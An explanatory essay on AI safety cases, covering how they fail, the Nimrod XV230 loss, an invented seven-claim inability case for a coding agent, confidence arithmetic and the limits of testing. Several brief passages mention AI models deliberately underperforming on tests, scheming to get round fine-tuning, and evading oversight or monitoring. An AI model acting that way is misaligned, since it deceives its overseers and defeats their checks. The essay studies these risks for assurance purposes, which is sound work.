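# Safety cases for AI systems: how far their failures can be traced to individual claims

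## What a safety case is and how one can fail

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. The organisation that builds or runs the system usually writes the case before a major decision, such as whether to start up a reactor or put an aircraft into service. A reviewer checks it, and a regulator or board of directors then decides. Nuclear operators, railways, petrochemical plants and armed forces have used safety cases for decades, and developers of advanced AI systems have begun using them in the last few years.

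*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a safety case from a collection of test results and from a checklist of good practice. In a safety case, the developer has to argue for an outcome, namely that the system is safe, and reviewers presume it unsafe until the argument persuades them. A collection of test results doesn't explain why the results are enough, and a developer can follow every item on a checklist and still end up with a dangerous product.

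A safety case contains many claims, and a good number of them must all be true for its conclusion to be secure. When the conclusion turns out to be wrong, someone has to work out which claim was wrong.

### The parts of a case

Buhl and colleagues illustrate the method with a sketch of a safety case for an imaginary AI model that anyone with a free online account can use. The top-level claim, which is the statement about safety that the case is meant to establish, is that the model poses no unacceptable risk. In the sketch, this means that the chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths must stay below one in ten million per year.

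A claim is any statement in the case that can be true or false. The lower claims in the sketch are that the model stays below certain "red lines", levels of ability at which it would become dangerous. Together they make up an inability argument, an argument that a system is safe because it lacks the ability to cause the harm. The evidence includes ability test results, a consultation with experts on where to set the red lines, and a report from outsiders who tried to make the model misbehave. The case also has a scope, the conditions under which it holds. Buhl and colleagues allow a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and surrounding software, and for some further training. Once the developer has used up that margin, it must write a new case.

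Authors most often leave out the warrants. A warrant is the claim that justifies a step from evidence, or from lower claims, to a higher claim. Nobody can find out whether a model would help to kill a thousand people by letting it try, so testers set proxy tasks, which stand in for the harmful act. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, spell out what a developer must then believe:

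- a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real thing;
- the testers' extra training of the model reliably brought out whatever ability it had;
- the model will not gain the ability later, while it is in use;
- the testers are about as good as real attackers at thinking up ways to do harm.

Any of these can be false while every recorded test result is accurate.

A defeater is a specific, stated reason to doubt a claim or a step of the argument. "The testers had two days and a criminal would have months" is a defeater for the belief about attackers, but "AI is unpredictable" is too vague to be one. A developer who does not want to rely on a single line of argument may add another, for example that monitoring software would stop the harmful act even if the model were capable of it. Each of these lines of argument is called a leg, and each is meant to support the same claim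 by itself.

### Two notations

Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram, and two notations are common. Claims Argument Evidence (CAE) has a separate element for the warrant, the justification that ties a particular claim to its evidence, and calls it an "argument". In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), rectangles marked G hold claims, called goals, and parallelograms marked S hold strategies, which briefly describe how the author means to justify a goal. GSN users reserve the word "argument" for the whole hierarchy of claims.

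This difference matters somewhat to anyone who later looks for a fault. A GSN strategy might read "argue over each red line in turn". The top-level claim then depends on the list of red lines being complete, but an author can finish the diagram without writing down that assumption. CAE makes the omission easier to see, though it does not prevent it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) points to a published CAE case in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests on evidence with no argument in between.

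Diagrams can also mislead by looking thorough. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, the English judge Charles Haddon-Cave (2017) described GSN drawings that were yards long and warned of a "false comfort in complexity". He also warned that an author who starts from the goal "the system is safe" may shape the argument to reach that conclusion. He described a trap that Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, had identified, in which a box in the diagram states that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated, but the hazard log it refers to is much less tidy.

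### From nuclear regulation to AI

Feakins and colleagues date the formal introduction of the safety case to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, assurance then mostly meant following design rules. A run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited that approach. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) argue that it worked badly because companies ticked boxes instead of studying their risks, and because fixed standards held back new technology. Kelly (2011) adds that developers know more about their products than regulators do, which is a reason to make the developer produce the safety argument.

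The method spread to defence, aerospace, health care and self-driving cars, but it is hard to say whether it improves safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins find little empirical evidence of the benefits of safety cases. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this but note that most practitioners think safety cases are effective.

Two 2024 papers applied safety cases to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Clymer and colleagues sorted the possible arguments into four types. A developer can argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. They expected developers to move through these arguments in that order as systems grew more capable. Buhl and colleagues examined how companies and regulators could use safety cases in release decisions. The UK's AI Security Institute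 started a research programme on safety cases the same year and based draft cases on Clymer and colleagues' categories.

Developers have since partly adopted safety cases. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing severe risks. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI also had safety case guidelines, and outside reviewers had examined a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was unable to scheme, or work covertly against its developer.

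Safety cases are new to AI, and specialists from older industries dispute how well AI researchers have adopted them. Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers tend to write the case at the end, from test results, whereas an aerospace engineer would build it up from the first design decisions onwards. If they are right, a training mistake that leads to a failure may not match any claim in the case, because a case made up of test results contains few claims about how the developer trained the system.

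### Three things that people call failure

People say that a safety case has failed when an incident contradicts its top-level claim, when a test result contradicts a lower claim, or when a reviewer finds that a claim lacks support, although the claim may well be true. Localisation, which means finding the false claim or claims in a failed case, requires different work in each situation.

An incident is the most serious evidence against a safety case, but the least precise about which claims are false. Suppose the top-level claim T follows from claims C1 to Cn, warrants included. If an incident shows that T is false, at least one of C1 to Cn must also be false, but logic alone does not identify which. If a case has several legs, each sufficient by itself to establish T, the incident shows that every leg contains at least one false claim. Top-level claims about probability need more care,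 because a single disaster does not strictly contradict the claim that disasters have a chance below one in ten million per year. However, a disaster soon after release is a very strong reason to give that claim up.

If a test result contradicts a lower-level claim, it shows which claim is false, provided that nobody doubts the test. For example, a developer may have claimed that a model cannot complete a certain task, and the model then completes it. The remaining question is which higher-level claims have lost their support. The top-level claim may still be true, and another line of argument may still support it.

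A claim that a reviewer finds unsupported may still be true. Kaas and Habli treat a safety claim as a claim to knowledge, which requires both that the claim be true and that a reliable process justify belief in it. A well-justified claim sometimes turns out false, which is why they call the knowledge fallible, and a poorly justified claim may be true by luck. The remedy for an unsupported claim is better evidence, and a reviewer who says it has been refuted overstates the finding. If an incident follows, the unsupported claims are still an obvious place to start investigating.

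### The loss of Nimrod XV230

All of this happened to the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Haddon-Cave had no doubt that a very hot air duct in a bay next to one of the fuel tanks lit the fire on Nimrod XV230 (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a reprint of the review's summary). The fuel most probably came from an overflow during refuelling, and a leaking pipe coupling was the next most likely source. Manufacturers had brought fuel and heat together in stages, fitting the original duct in about 1969, adding to it in about 1979 and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

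The Nimrod had a safety case, drawn up between 2001 and 2005. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases, and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third. The technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The work cost more than £400,000, according to the review, as quoted in the London Review of Books article *Normalisation of Deviance*.

The most important entry was Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the hot duct. BAE Systems never assessed it properly and handed it over marked both "Open" and "Unclassified". The ministry's team then had to settle the outstanding hazards, and it graded H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave judged that this was plainly wrong. Air Commodore George Baber, who had led the team, told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had rated an explosion in the bay "improbable" and should have rated it higher, according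 to a news report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*.

BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so the percentages overlap and cannot be added. Some of the case's faults were omissions. According to Haddon-Cave, its authors missed the danger from the refuelling equipment and did not address the absence of a fire suppression system in the bay.

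Haddon-Cave treated H73 as the critical entry, and he held that a case drawn up with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the loss. But he directed most of his criticism at how people had produced the case. BAE Systems had rushed the work and, at the handover meetings, had deliberately not disclosed how much of it was unfinished. The ministry's team had not read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ had signed the work off without reading any of them. Nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. He saw years of cuts and reorganisation at the ministry as an underlying cause, and he criticised ten people by their posts, including two senior officials who had presided over the cuts. In its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009), BAE Systems accepted failings in how it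 had applied its own procedures, and apologised.

The attention to process seems right as an explanation of why nobody caught the error, but it doesn't identify which claim was false. A person repairing a case needs to know both. If the ministry's team had graded H73 correctly and changed nothing else, the grades for the other outstanding hazards would still have rested on what Haddon-Cave called a "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic basis".

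Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would look for danger instead of assuming safety. In his December 2009 statement, *Nimrod Review*, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But Feakins and colleagues list the ministry among the authorities that considered risk cases and rejected them. Clymer and colleagues revived the idea for AI in a different form, in which outside experts write a risk case for evaluators to read alongside the developer's safety case.

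The timing is the most instructive part of this case for localisation. The fire contradicted the top-level claim in 2006. Nearly two years earlier, in November 2004, the same kind of duct had ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. That rupture directly concerned one component, and Haddon-Cave thought it should have been a "wake up call". From 2004, anyone who read the hazard log could also have seen that a large share of its entries lacked adequate support, but could not have told from the log alone which open entry would prove fatal. Investigators later traced the failure to H73 because they could reconstruct a physical mechanism, fuel meeting a hot pipe, and the log had an entry for that pipe.

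An AI developer will seldom have this much evidence. The claims in its safety case concern what a model can do and what the tests would have revealed. After a failure, it may be impossible to reconstruct the mechanism, and several warrants may be equally open to doubt. How far can such a failure be traced to particular claims, and by what steps?

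## Writing a safety case out as a list of claims

To trace a failure to particular claims, an investigator first needs a complete list of them. Safety cases seldom include one, so the investigator has to derive it from the tree of claims, which runs from the top-level claim down to the evidence. The list must be a set of premises that together entail the top-level claim, meaning that if all the premises are true, the top-level claim must also be true.

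### From a diagram to a list

The investigator works from the top of the argument down, asking at each step whether the lower claims could all be true while the claim above them is false. If they could, a warrant is missing, and the investigator adds it as a further claim. Once every step has its warrant, the claims in the middle layers follow from those below them, so the investigator can leave them off the list. The list then consists of the claims that evidence supports directly, plus all the warrants.

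Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how this works for cybersecurity. They took a template that Goemans and colleagues had published for an inability argument about cyberattacks, and filled in part of it with invented details. One claim in their version is that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the system offline. Three lower claims support it:

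- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day;
- staff revise the safety case within five days of detection;
- the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top-level claim becoming false.

The total time is one plus five plus one, or seven, only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. Barrett and colleagues write this condition down as a separate claim. The step then needs only two elementary rules of logic: conjunction introduction, which joins the separate claims into one statement, and modus ponens (from "A" and "if A then B", infer "B"), which gives the conclusion. A reviewer who suspects that a shutdown would wait two days for legal approval can dispute the claim that there are no gaps between activities.

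An author could make any step valid by adding the warrant "if the lower claims are true, the higher claim is true", but that wouldn't help anyone find a fault. A useful warrant states a fact that people can investigate, such as that there are no delays between the three activities.

### Why the steps should be deductive

Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of the research institute SRI International developed a method called Assurance 2.0, which builds on the CAE notation and turns the warrant into a "side-claim" that can be true or false. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) asks for each step to be deductive, meaning that if the lower claims and the side-claim are true, the claim above them must be true too. An author who cannot achieve this has to mark the step as inductive, meaning that the premises only make the conclusion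 likely, and take special care over it. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), their manifesto for the method, describes the whole argument as an approximation to a valid proof.

Evidence does not fit this scheme neatly, because a measurement may be wrong or may mean less than it seems to. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, deal with this by confining the uncertainty to the foot of the tree. Assessors weigh the evidence for each claim there, and if the weight passes a threshold, they treat the claim as a premise and reason deductively from then on. One measure of weight compares how probable the evidence E would be if the claim C were true with how probable it would be if C were false:

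weight = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Suppose C is "the model lacks this ability" and E is a score of zero. If the tasks are so hard that every model scores zero, E is equally probable whether or not C is true, so the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the test result has no weight.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an example by Michael Holloway, a NASA researcher, in which a father wants to know whether his son's friend Tim is a safe driver. The argument that he is rests on four claims: Tim meets the legal requirements for driving, he has had no accidents, he has a reputation for driving safely, and nothing in his life is likely to make him drive worse than usual. All four could be true of a reckless young man who has been lucky. If Tim then crashes, the father can check each claim, find it true, and still not know where the reasoning went wrong.

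An investigator faces the same difficulty whenever a step is only inductive. The rule that a false conclusion means at least one false premise holds only for deductive arguments. In an inductive argument, the fault may be in the step itself, which has no corresponding written claim.

Adding a warrant puts the doubtful step on the list as a claim that somebody can test or withdraw. It does not remove any doubt. The claim "any driver who meets these four conditions is safe" would make the argument about Tim valid, but few fathers would believe it.

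A more serious worry, which Bloomfield and Rushby themselves share, is that AI developers may not be able to find warrants that are both strong enough and true. Engineers who write a safety case for an existing system have to discover why it is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby think this may be impossible for machine learning systems, which lack the kind of design that would supply the reasons. They also complain that AI testing has no theories connecting measurements, such as test scores, to useful claims, such as how a system will behave in use.

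### Seven claims about a coding agent

The following invented case is small enough to follow through every step of an investigation. A company wants to use a coding agent, an AI system that writes, edits and runs software with little supervision. The agent may change the company's production systems, the live ones that customers depend on, only with an engineer's approval. The top-level claim, T, is that the agent will make no unauthorised change to these systems over six months.

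The company offers an inability argument. Its testers listed the abilities that an unauthorised change would require, such as getting round access controls, and gave the model 200 proxy tasks meant to reveal them. The argument has seven premises when written out in full.

| Claim | What could happen if only this claim were false |
|---|---|
| C1. Every route to an unauthorised change needs an ability on the list. | The agent finds an administrator's password in a file that it is editing, and uses it. Nothing on the list covers this. |
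| C2. A model with any listed ability would solve at least one of the 200 tasks if it tried. | The agent can get round the company's access controls, but the tasks all involve other kinds of control, and it fails them. |
| C3. The model tried. | The model has a listed ability but deliberately does badly in the test. |
| C4. The records show 0 of 200 tasks solved. | The records show three tasks solved, and the author of the case misread them. |
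| C5. The scoring was right. | The model solved 12 tasks, and faulty scoring software recorded them as failures. |
| C6. The deployed system is the tested one. | The company tests one version of the model and deploys a later, more capable one. |
| C7. Its abilities will not grow in the six months. | By the fourth month, the agent has stored enough notes on the company's software to gain a listed ability. |

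The top-level claim, T, follows from these claims. The model tried the tasks (C3) and solved none of them (C4 and C5). A model that tried and had any of the listed abilities would have solved at least one (C2), so the tested model had none of these abilities. The same is true of the system that the company deploys (C6), for the whole six months (C7). An agent with none of the listed abilities has no route to an unauthorised change (C1), so T is true.

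None of the seven claims is redundant. In each situation in the table, the other six can be true and the agent can still make an unauthorised change, so those six do not entail T. However, a false claim does not guarantee an incident. An agent might have a listed ability and never use it, in which case the safety case would be faulty but the six months would pass without an incident.

Key words also have to keep the same meaning throughout. Barrett and colleagues warn that an argument built from simple logical rules can still go wrong if a term is ambiguous. Suppose an ability in C1 means anything the model can do once in a thousand attempts, while in C2 it means only what the model can do reliably. Both claims could then be true by their own definitions while T is false.

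T contains no probability, so a single unauthorised change contradicts it. Few testers would assert C2 without a probability, though. They might say that a model with a listed ability would have a 99 per cent chance of solving a task, and T would then need a probability too. Or they could leave C2 as it is and state separately how confident they are that it is true. Bloomfield and Rushby call the first approach internal assessment and the second external assessment.

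### How doubts add up

The argument for T is sound only if all its premises are true together. If the claims are independent, meaning that the truth of one has no bearing on the probability of another, the probability that all are true is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(all true) = p1 × p2 × … × pn

Twenty independent claims at 0.99 each give 0.82, and twenty at 0.95 give only 0.36.

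Claims in a safety case are rarely independent, since the same team with the same budget often stands behind several of them. A more cautious calculation adds up the doubts, where the doubt in a claim is 1 minus the confidence in it. However the claims are related, the probability that at least one is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts, because the sum counts any overlap more than once. This gives a lower bound:

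P(all true) ≥ 1 − (d1 + d2 + … + dn), or 0 if that is negative

| Number of claims | Confidence in each | All true, if independent | All true, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.36 | 0 |

The probability that all the claims are true equals the lower bound when no two of them could be false at once. (Barrett and colleagues mistakenly give independence as the condition.) If twenty claims at 0.95 are either all true or all false, the probability is 0.95. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of twenty claims may therefore be justified in any confidence between 0 and 0.95 that all of them are true. All these figures concern the soundness of the argument. The probability that T is true is at least as high, because the agent may do no harm even if a premise is false.

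Extra premises lower confidence, whereas an extra leg can raise it. Suppose the company also argues that monitoring software would block any unauthorised change, whatever the agent's abilities. If each leg has a 0.1 chance of failing, and the two fail independently, both fail with a probability of only 0.01. But the list of abilities and the monitoring software may both depend on the company's inventory of production systems. A system missing from the inventory would escape both. If the inventory has a 0.05 chance of being incomplete, and each leg has a 0.1 chance of failing for reasons of its own, the probability that both fail is

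0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 0.06

This is six times the earlier figure. If the 0.1 for each leg already includes the risk of an incomplete inventory, the answer is about 0.053. Either way, most of the remaining doubt comes from the one premise the legs share, so when a case has several legs, its author should mark any claim that appears more than once in the list.

In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) use a side-claim to account for whether two sources of evidence are independent. In their example, testing gives 95 per cent confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines code without running it, gives 90 per cent. Multiplying the doubts (0.05 × 0.10) leaves a doubt of 0.5 per cent, or 99.5 per cent confidence. They then multiply this by their 90 per cent confidence that the two methods are diverse and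 independent, which gives 89.5 per cent. They take the result to mean that diversity adds little when the side-claim is weak. But 89.5 per cent is less than testing gave by itself, and a second method that merely repeats the first is no reason to trust the first less. The result is too low because the calculation treats both methods as worthless if they are not independent.

### Confidence in a cyber inability case

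Barrett and colleagues applied the product and the sum of doubts to their seven-day example, using invented probabilities. For the claims about detection, revision and shutdown, they set the confidence justified by the evidence at 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and the confidence in the warrants that connect the evidence to the claims at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7. They set their confidence in a further warrant, that no delays occur between the activities, at 0.8. The product of all seven values is 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, so the lower bound is 0.

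Barrett and colleagues also calculated that a developer would need about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of the seven inputs to reach 95 per cent confidence in the seven-day claim. They expect this to be extremely difficult, particularly for claims about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable system. The example is only a small part of a full case, so the confidence needed in each input would be even higher in practice.

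To find less arbitrary inputs, they adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the others' answers, and revise. They replaced the human experts with 50 instances of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and assigned them 40 professional roles. On 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, this panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters, meaning that its probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. The panel then estimated how likely each of eight defeaters in the original template was to prove justified. Seven of the estimates fell between 62 and 73 per cent. The panel gave 19 per cent to the eighth, the possibility that a model schemes to get round fine-tuning, which is the extra training that testers use for elicitation (trying to make a model show the full extent of an ability).

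Ten repeated runs gave similar numbers, which is good evidence that the procedure is reproducible but much weaker evidence that the numbers are right. Fifty copies of one model share the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, and success on general forecasting questions is little indication of whether a model can judge the quality of a cybersecurity test. Barrett and colleagues conclude that confidence is hard to quantify, but that trying to do so can improve a safety case.

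### The dispute over numbers

Some safety engineers doubt that anyone should make such calculations at all. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* and knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when practitioners used them. Those who proposed the methods had usually offered an example with a plausible answer, and had seldom run controlled experiments or studied past cases.

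Graydon and Holloway then altered the examples and got implausible results. In one, the argument for a system's safety depended on a complete list of hazards. When they cut the confidence in that list from 99.9 to 0.01 per cent, the calculated confidence in safety fell only from about 90 to 86 per cent. In another, 19 well-supported claims outweighed one with almost no support. They also showed that the results of averaging methods depend on how an author divides the argument. Two claims at 95 and 50 per cent average 72.5 per cent, but splitting the stronger claim into ten, each at 95 per cent, raises the average to 90.9 per cent.

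Bloomfield and Rushby reply in their 2025 report that most of these results come from doing arithmetic on unsound arguments. In Assurance 2.0, assessors first decide whether each premise is true, and they would stop at a hazard list that deserved 0.01 per cent confidence. Even if they went on, Bloomfield and Rushby's own formula would multiply by the confidence in the list and give 0.009 per cent. The two regard the splitting example as contrived, because each of ten smaller pieces of evidence would deserve less confidence than the whole.

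This reply deals well with the extreme examples, but it does not answer the complaint about evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby also support their formulas with worked examples, but they admit that the probabilities in one were "plucked from the air". Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 took a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby have also changed their advice. They no longer recommend the product and the sum of doubts for general use, because both give lower figures as an argument grows and take little account of its structure. They now choose a formula according to how the lower claims are related. For three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8, the formulas they list give results from 0.55 to 0.997, so an assessor's view of how the claims are related can matter more than the confidences themselves.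 They still use the product for Barrett and colleagues' example, since each activity depends on the success of the one before. They get 0.22 instead of 0.17 because they leave out the warrant about delays.

A list like C1 to C7 leaves less choice about how to combine confidence in the individual claims. The argument is sound only if all seven are true, so confidence in the whole list cannot exceed confidence in its weakest claim. An average can exceed that limit, so it measures something else, roughly the share of possible problems that the case has dealt with. The product (adjusted for dependence where possible) and the sum of doubts are still the right calculations for judging whether every premise is true.

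Avoiding numbers can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the Bay of Pigs invasion, before which officials understood the phrase "fair chance" in different ways. They contrast this with the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the danger while engineers had serious concerns they had not quantified.

According to Barrett and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby attach little significance to the absolute values and recommend using them for comparison, for instance to see where more work would raise confidence most. Someone tracing a failure also needs this comparison. If the company had recorded a confidence of 0.999 in C4 and 0.8 in C2, an investigator would know that its own assessors had trusted C2 less before anything went wrong.

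## Sorting the claims by whether they can be tested directly

The seven claims about the coding agent differ greatly in how easy they are to check. An engineer can confirm in an hour that the records show no solved tasks (C4), but nobody knows how to confirm that every route to an unauthorised change requires an ability on the company's list (C1). An investigator can sort the claims into those that a quick check will settle and those that will stay open to argument.

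A direct test is a check whose result bears on one claim and relies only on premises that nobody in the dispute doubts. Most tests also need other premises, called auxiliary claims. To predict a test score from the claim "the model lacks this ability", for example, a tester has to assume, among other things, that the tasks require the ability. When a prediction fails, any of these auxiliary claims may be at fault. Whether a test is direct therefore depends partly on what the people in the dispute already accept.

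### Six questions to ask of each claim

The following questions sort a list of claims into six classes. The person sorting asks them in order and stops at the first "yes".

1. Does the claim depend on a choice about what a word means or how much risk is acceptable? It is a definition or a threshold.
2. Is it about what will happen after the author finishes the case? It is a claim about the future.
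3. Does it say that a list leaves nothing out? It is a claim of completeness.
4. Does it say that something never happens, whatever the input? It is a "never" claim.
5. Does it concern what a system is able to do, judged by tasks that stand in for the real thing? It is a claim about ability.
6. Does it describe a record, file or setting that exists now? Someone can inspect it.

The order of the questions matters because some claims fit two classes. C7, for example, is about both ability and the future, and the future is the greater obstacle to testing it. If every answer is "no", the claim is probably too vague, and its author should rewrite it.

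| Claim | Class | A possible check | What the check takes for granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1. The list of abilities covers every route | Completeness | Ask outsiders to find a missing route | They would think of it |
| C2. The tasks would reveal any listed ability | Ability | Give the tasks to a model that has the abilities | The two models work in similar ways |
| C3. The model tried | Ability | Train it further on similar tasks and see if its score jumps | Training would overcome deliberate failure |
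| C4. The records show 0 of 200 | Inspection | Read the records | The records are genuine |
| C5. The scoring was right | Inspection | Rescore a sample by hand | The human scorers are right |
| C6. The deployed system is the tested one | Inspection | Compare files and settings | The comparison covers everything relevant |
| C7. Abilities will not grow | Future | Repeat the tests every month | The tests still work, and little changes between them |

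### Records and settings

A reviewer can test C4 just by reading the records, unless somebody doubts the records themselves. Testing C5 takes more work. Suppose the scoring software recorded 12 solved tasks as failures. A reviewer who rescores 20 tasks, chosen at random, has a 73 per cent chance of finding at least one of these errors. With 50 tasks, the chance is 97 per cent. But if the software got only one task wrong, a sample of 50 has just a 25 per cent chance of including it. A single wrong score makes C5 false, so a sample without errors supports the claim but doesn't prove it. Since there are only 200 tasks in total, the reviewer might as well rescore them all.

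For C6, an engineer can compare digital fingerprints of the two model files. The comparison also has to cover the scaffolding, the software that supplies the model's prompts, tools and memory. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a table of defeaters for an inability argument about a company called RobotCorp. One that remains open is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might add an ability that the evaluated model lacked, which could happen even if the two model files were identical.

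### Abilities judged by proxy tasks

If the model solves a proxy task, it has shown that it can do that task, whether or not C2 and C3 are true. If it fails, the company needs both claims to conclude that the model lacks the ability, and a score of zero supports neither.

Testers can try to refute C2 by giving the 200 tasks to another model that has already got round similar access controls. If that model also scores zero, the tasks are a bad test. If it scores well, the result supports C2, but only for models that approach the work in a similar way. The RobotCorp table also lists a defeater on this point, which is that a model might get past oversight by non-human means that don't require human-level stealth. According to the table, two of the argument's claims, one about stealth and one about situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances), rest on the same method,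 proxy evaluation. A flaw in that method could undermine both.

A model may also fail for mundane reasons, such as a broken tool. *V$^3$AST-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for coding agents, accounts for this by pairing each of its 212 risky tasks with a harmless twin. In one risky task, a failing check blocks a merge (the step that adds new code to a shared program), and the agent must not force it through. In the twin, the checks pass. The benchmark counts a risky task only if the agent completes its twin in all four attempts. The agent is then marked as compromised if it takes a prohibited action in any of four attempts at the risky task. An agent that can't merge code therefore earns no credit for leaving the block in place. The company could use the same design to show that its model was at least working properly when it failed the 200 tasks.

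### Things that never happen

The second leg of the company's case includes the claim that the monitoring software would block any unauthorised change. Unlike C1 to C7, this is a "never" claim, so one counterexample would refute it. Trials without a failure can't prove it, however many are run, but they do limit how often an unauthorised change could plausibly get through.

If each trial has the same probability p of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

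(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 200 clean trials, the bound is about 1.5 per cent. To get it down to 1 in 40,000, a tester needs about 120,000 clean trials.

Even that may not be enough. Suppose the agent will do 40,000 jobs in the six months. If it makes an unauthorised change in 1 job out of 40,000 on average, the chance of at least one such change is 63 per cent. To bring that chance down to 5 per cent, the rate has to be about 1 in 780,000, and showing that the agent meets that rate takes about 2.3 million trials without an unauthorised change.

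The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) stresses that test cases must be statistically representative of what the software will meet in operation, and that results from one environment don't predict reliability in another. The company's 200 proxy tasks are not a random sample of the agent's daily jobs, so they cannot count towards the 2.3 million. Random sampling is a poor guide when an attacker chooses the inputs, because the attacker will look for the cases that a random sample misses.

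Littlewood and Strigini wanted to know whether testing could ever support the figures that regulators ask for, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They took a Bayesian approach, in which an observer starts with a prior belief and revises it as evidence comes in. If the observer starts in ignorance and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for a further t hours is

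t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So the system has an even chance of running without failure for as long again as it already has. For an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first observe a billion such hours, which is about 114,000 years. Strong prior beliefs reduce the observation needed, but the conclusion then rests mostly on those beliefs. In one of their examples, an observer who tests for only 1,000 hours and wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours has to believe more or less from the start that the system will achieve them.

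Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, reached a similar result that year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Fixing faults along the way doesn't make the method practical. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent to under 0.1 per cent over the first six fixes. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

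These limits vary between software systems. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, a system that receives one input a month, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need only 16 days of testing. AI developers can run many copies of an agent at once, so a million trials may be feasible for them. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, but thought the main doubt had moved to the test equipment, including the oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. For the coding agent, this is C5. Over 2.3 million trials, a scorer that overlooks one violation in ten might miss the event the testers are looking for.

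Mathematical proof is an alternative to statistical testing, because a proof can cover every input at once. Littlewood and Strigini cautioned in 1993 that people and software make mistakes in proofs, and that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, which may leave out something that matters.

### Complete lists and the Thule false alarm

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland picked up the rising moon and reported a massive Soviet missile attack. According to *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015), the signals reached the command centre, NORAD, with a stated certainty of 99.9 per cent. Some accounts describe the response as a calm check, others as close to panic. Scientists had a reliable fix within a few weeks.

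Wright's main point is that nobody had considered the moon when designing the system. The designers had thought about false alarms. Ray reports in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified US Air Force study, that the November 1957 requirement was for a network that would aspire to 100 per cent reliability and reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon. Thule had reached its initial operating state on 1 October 1960, four days before the alarm, and still lacked its tracking radar, which was meant partly to reduce false alarms.

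Radar engineers already knew that the moon returned echoes. DDR&E (1961), a Pentagon assessment of missile defence, notes that a few years earlier people had thought a single moon echo remarkable, whereas powerful transmitters now produced them in large numbers. These transmitters made the warning system possible, but they also meant that moon echoes could set it off.

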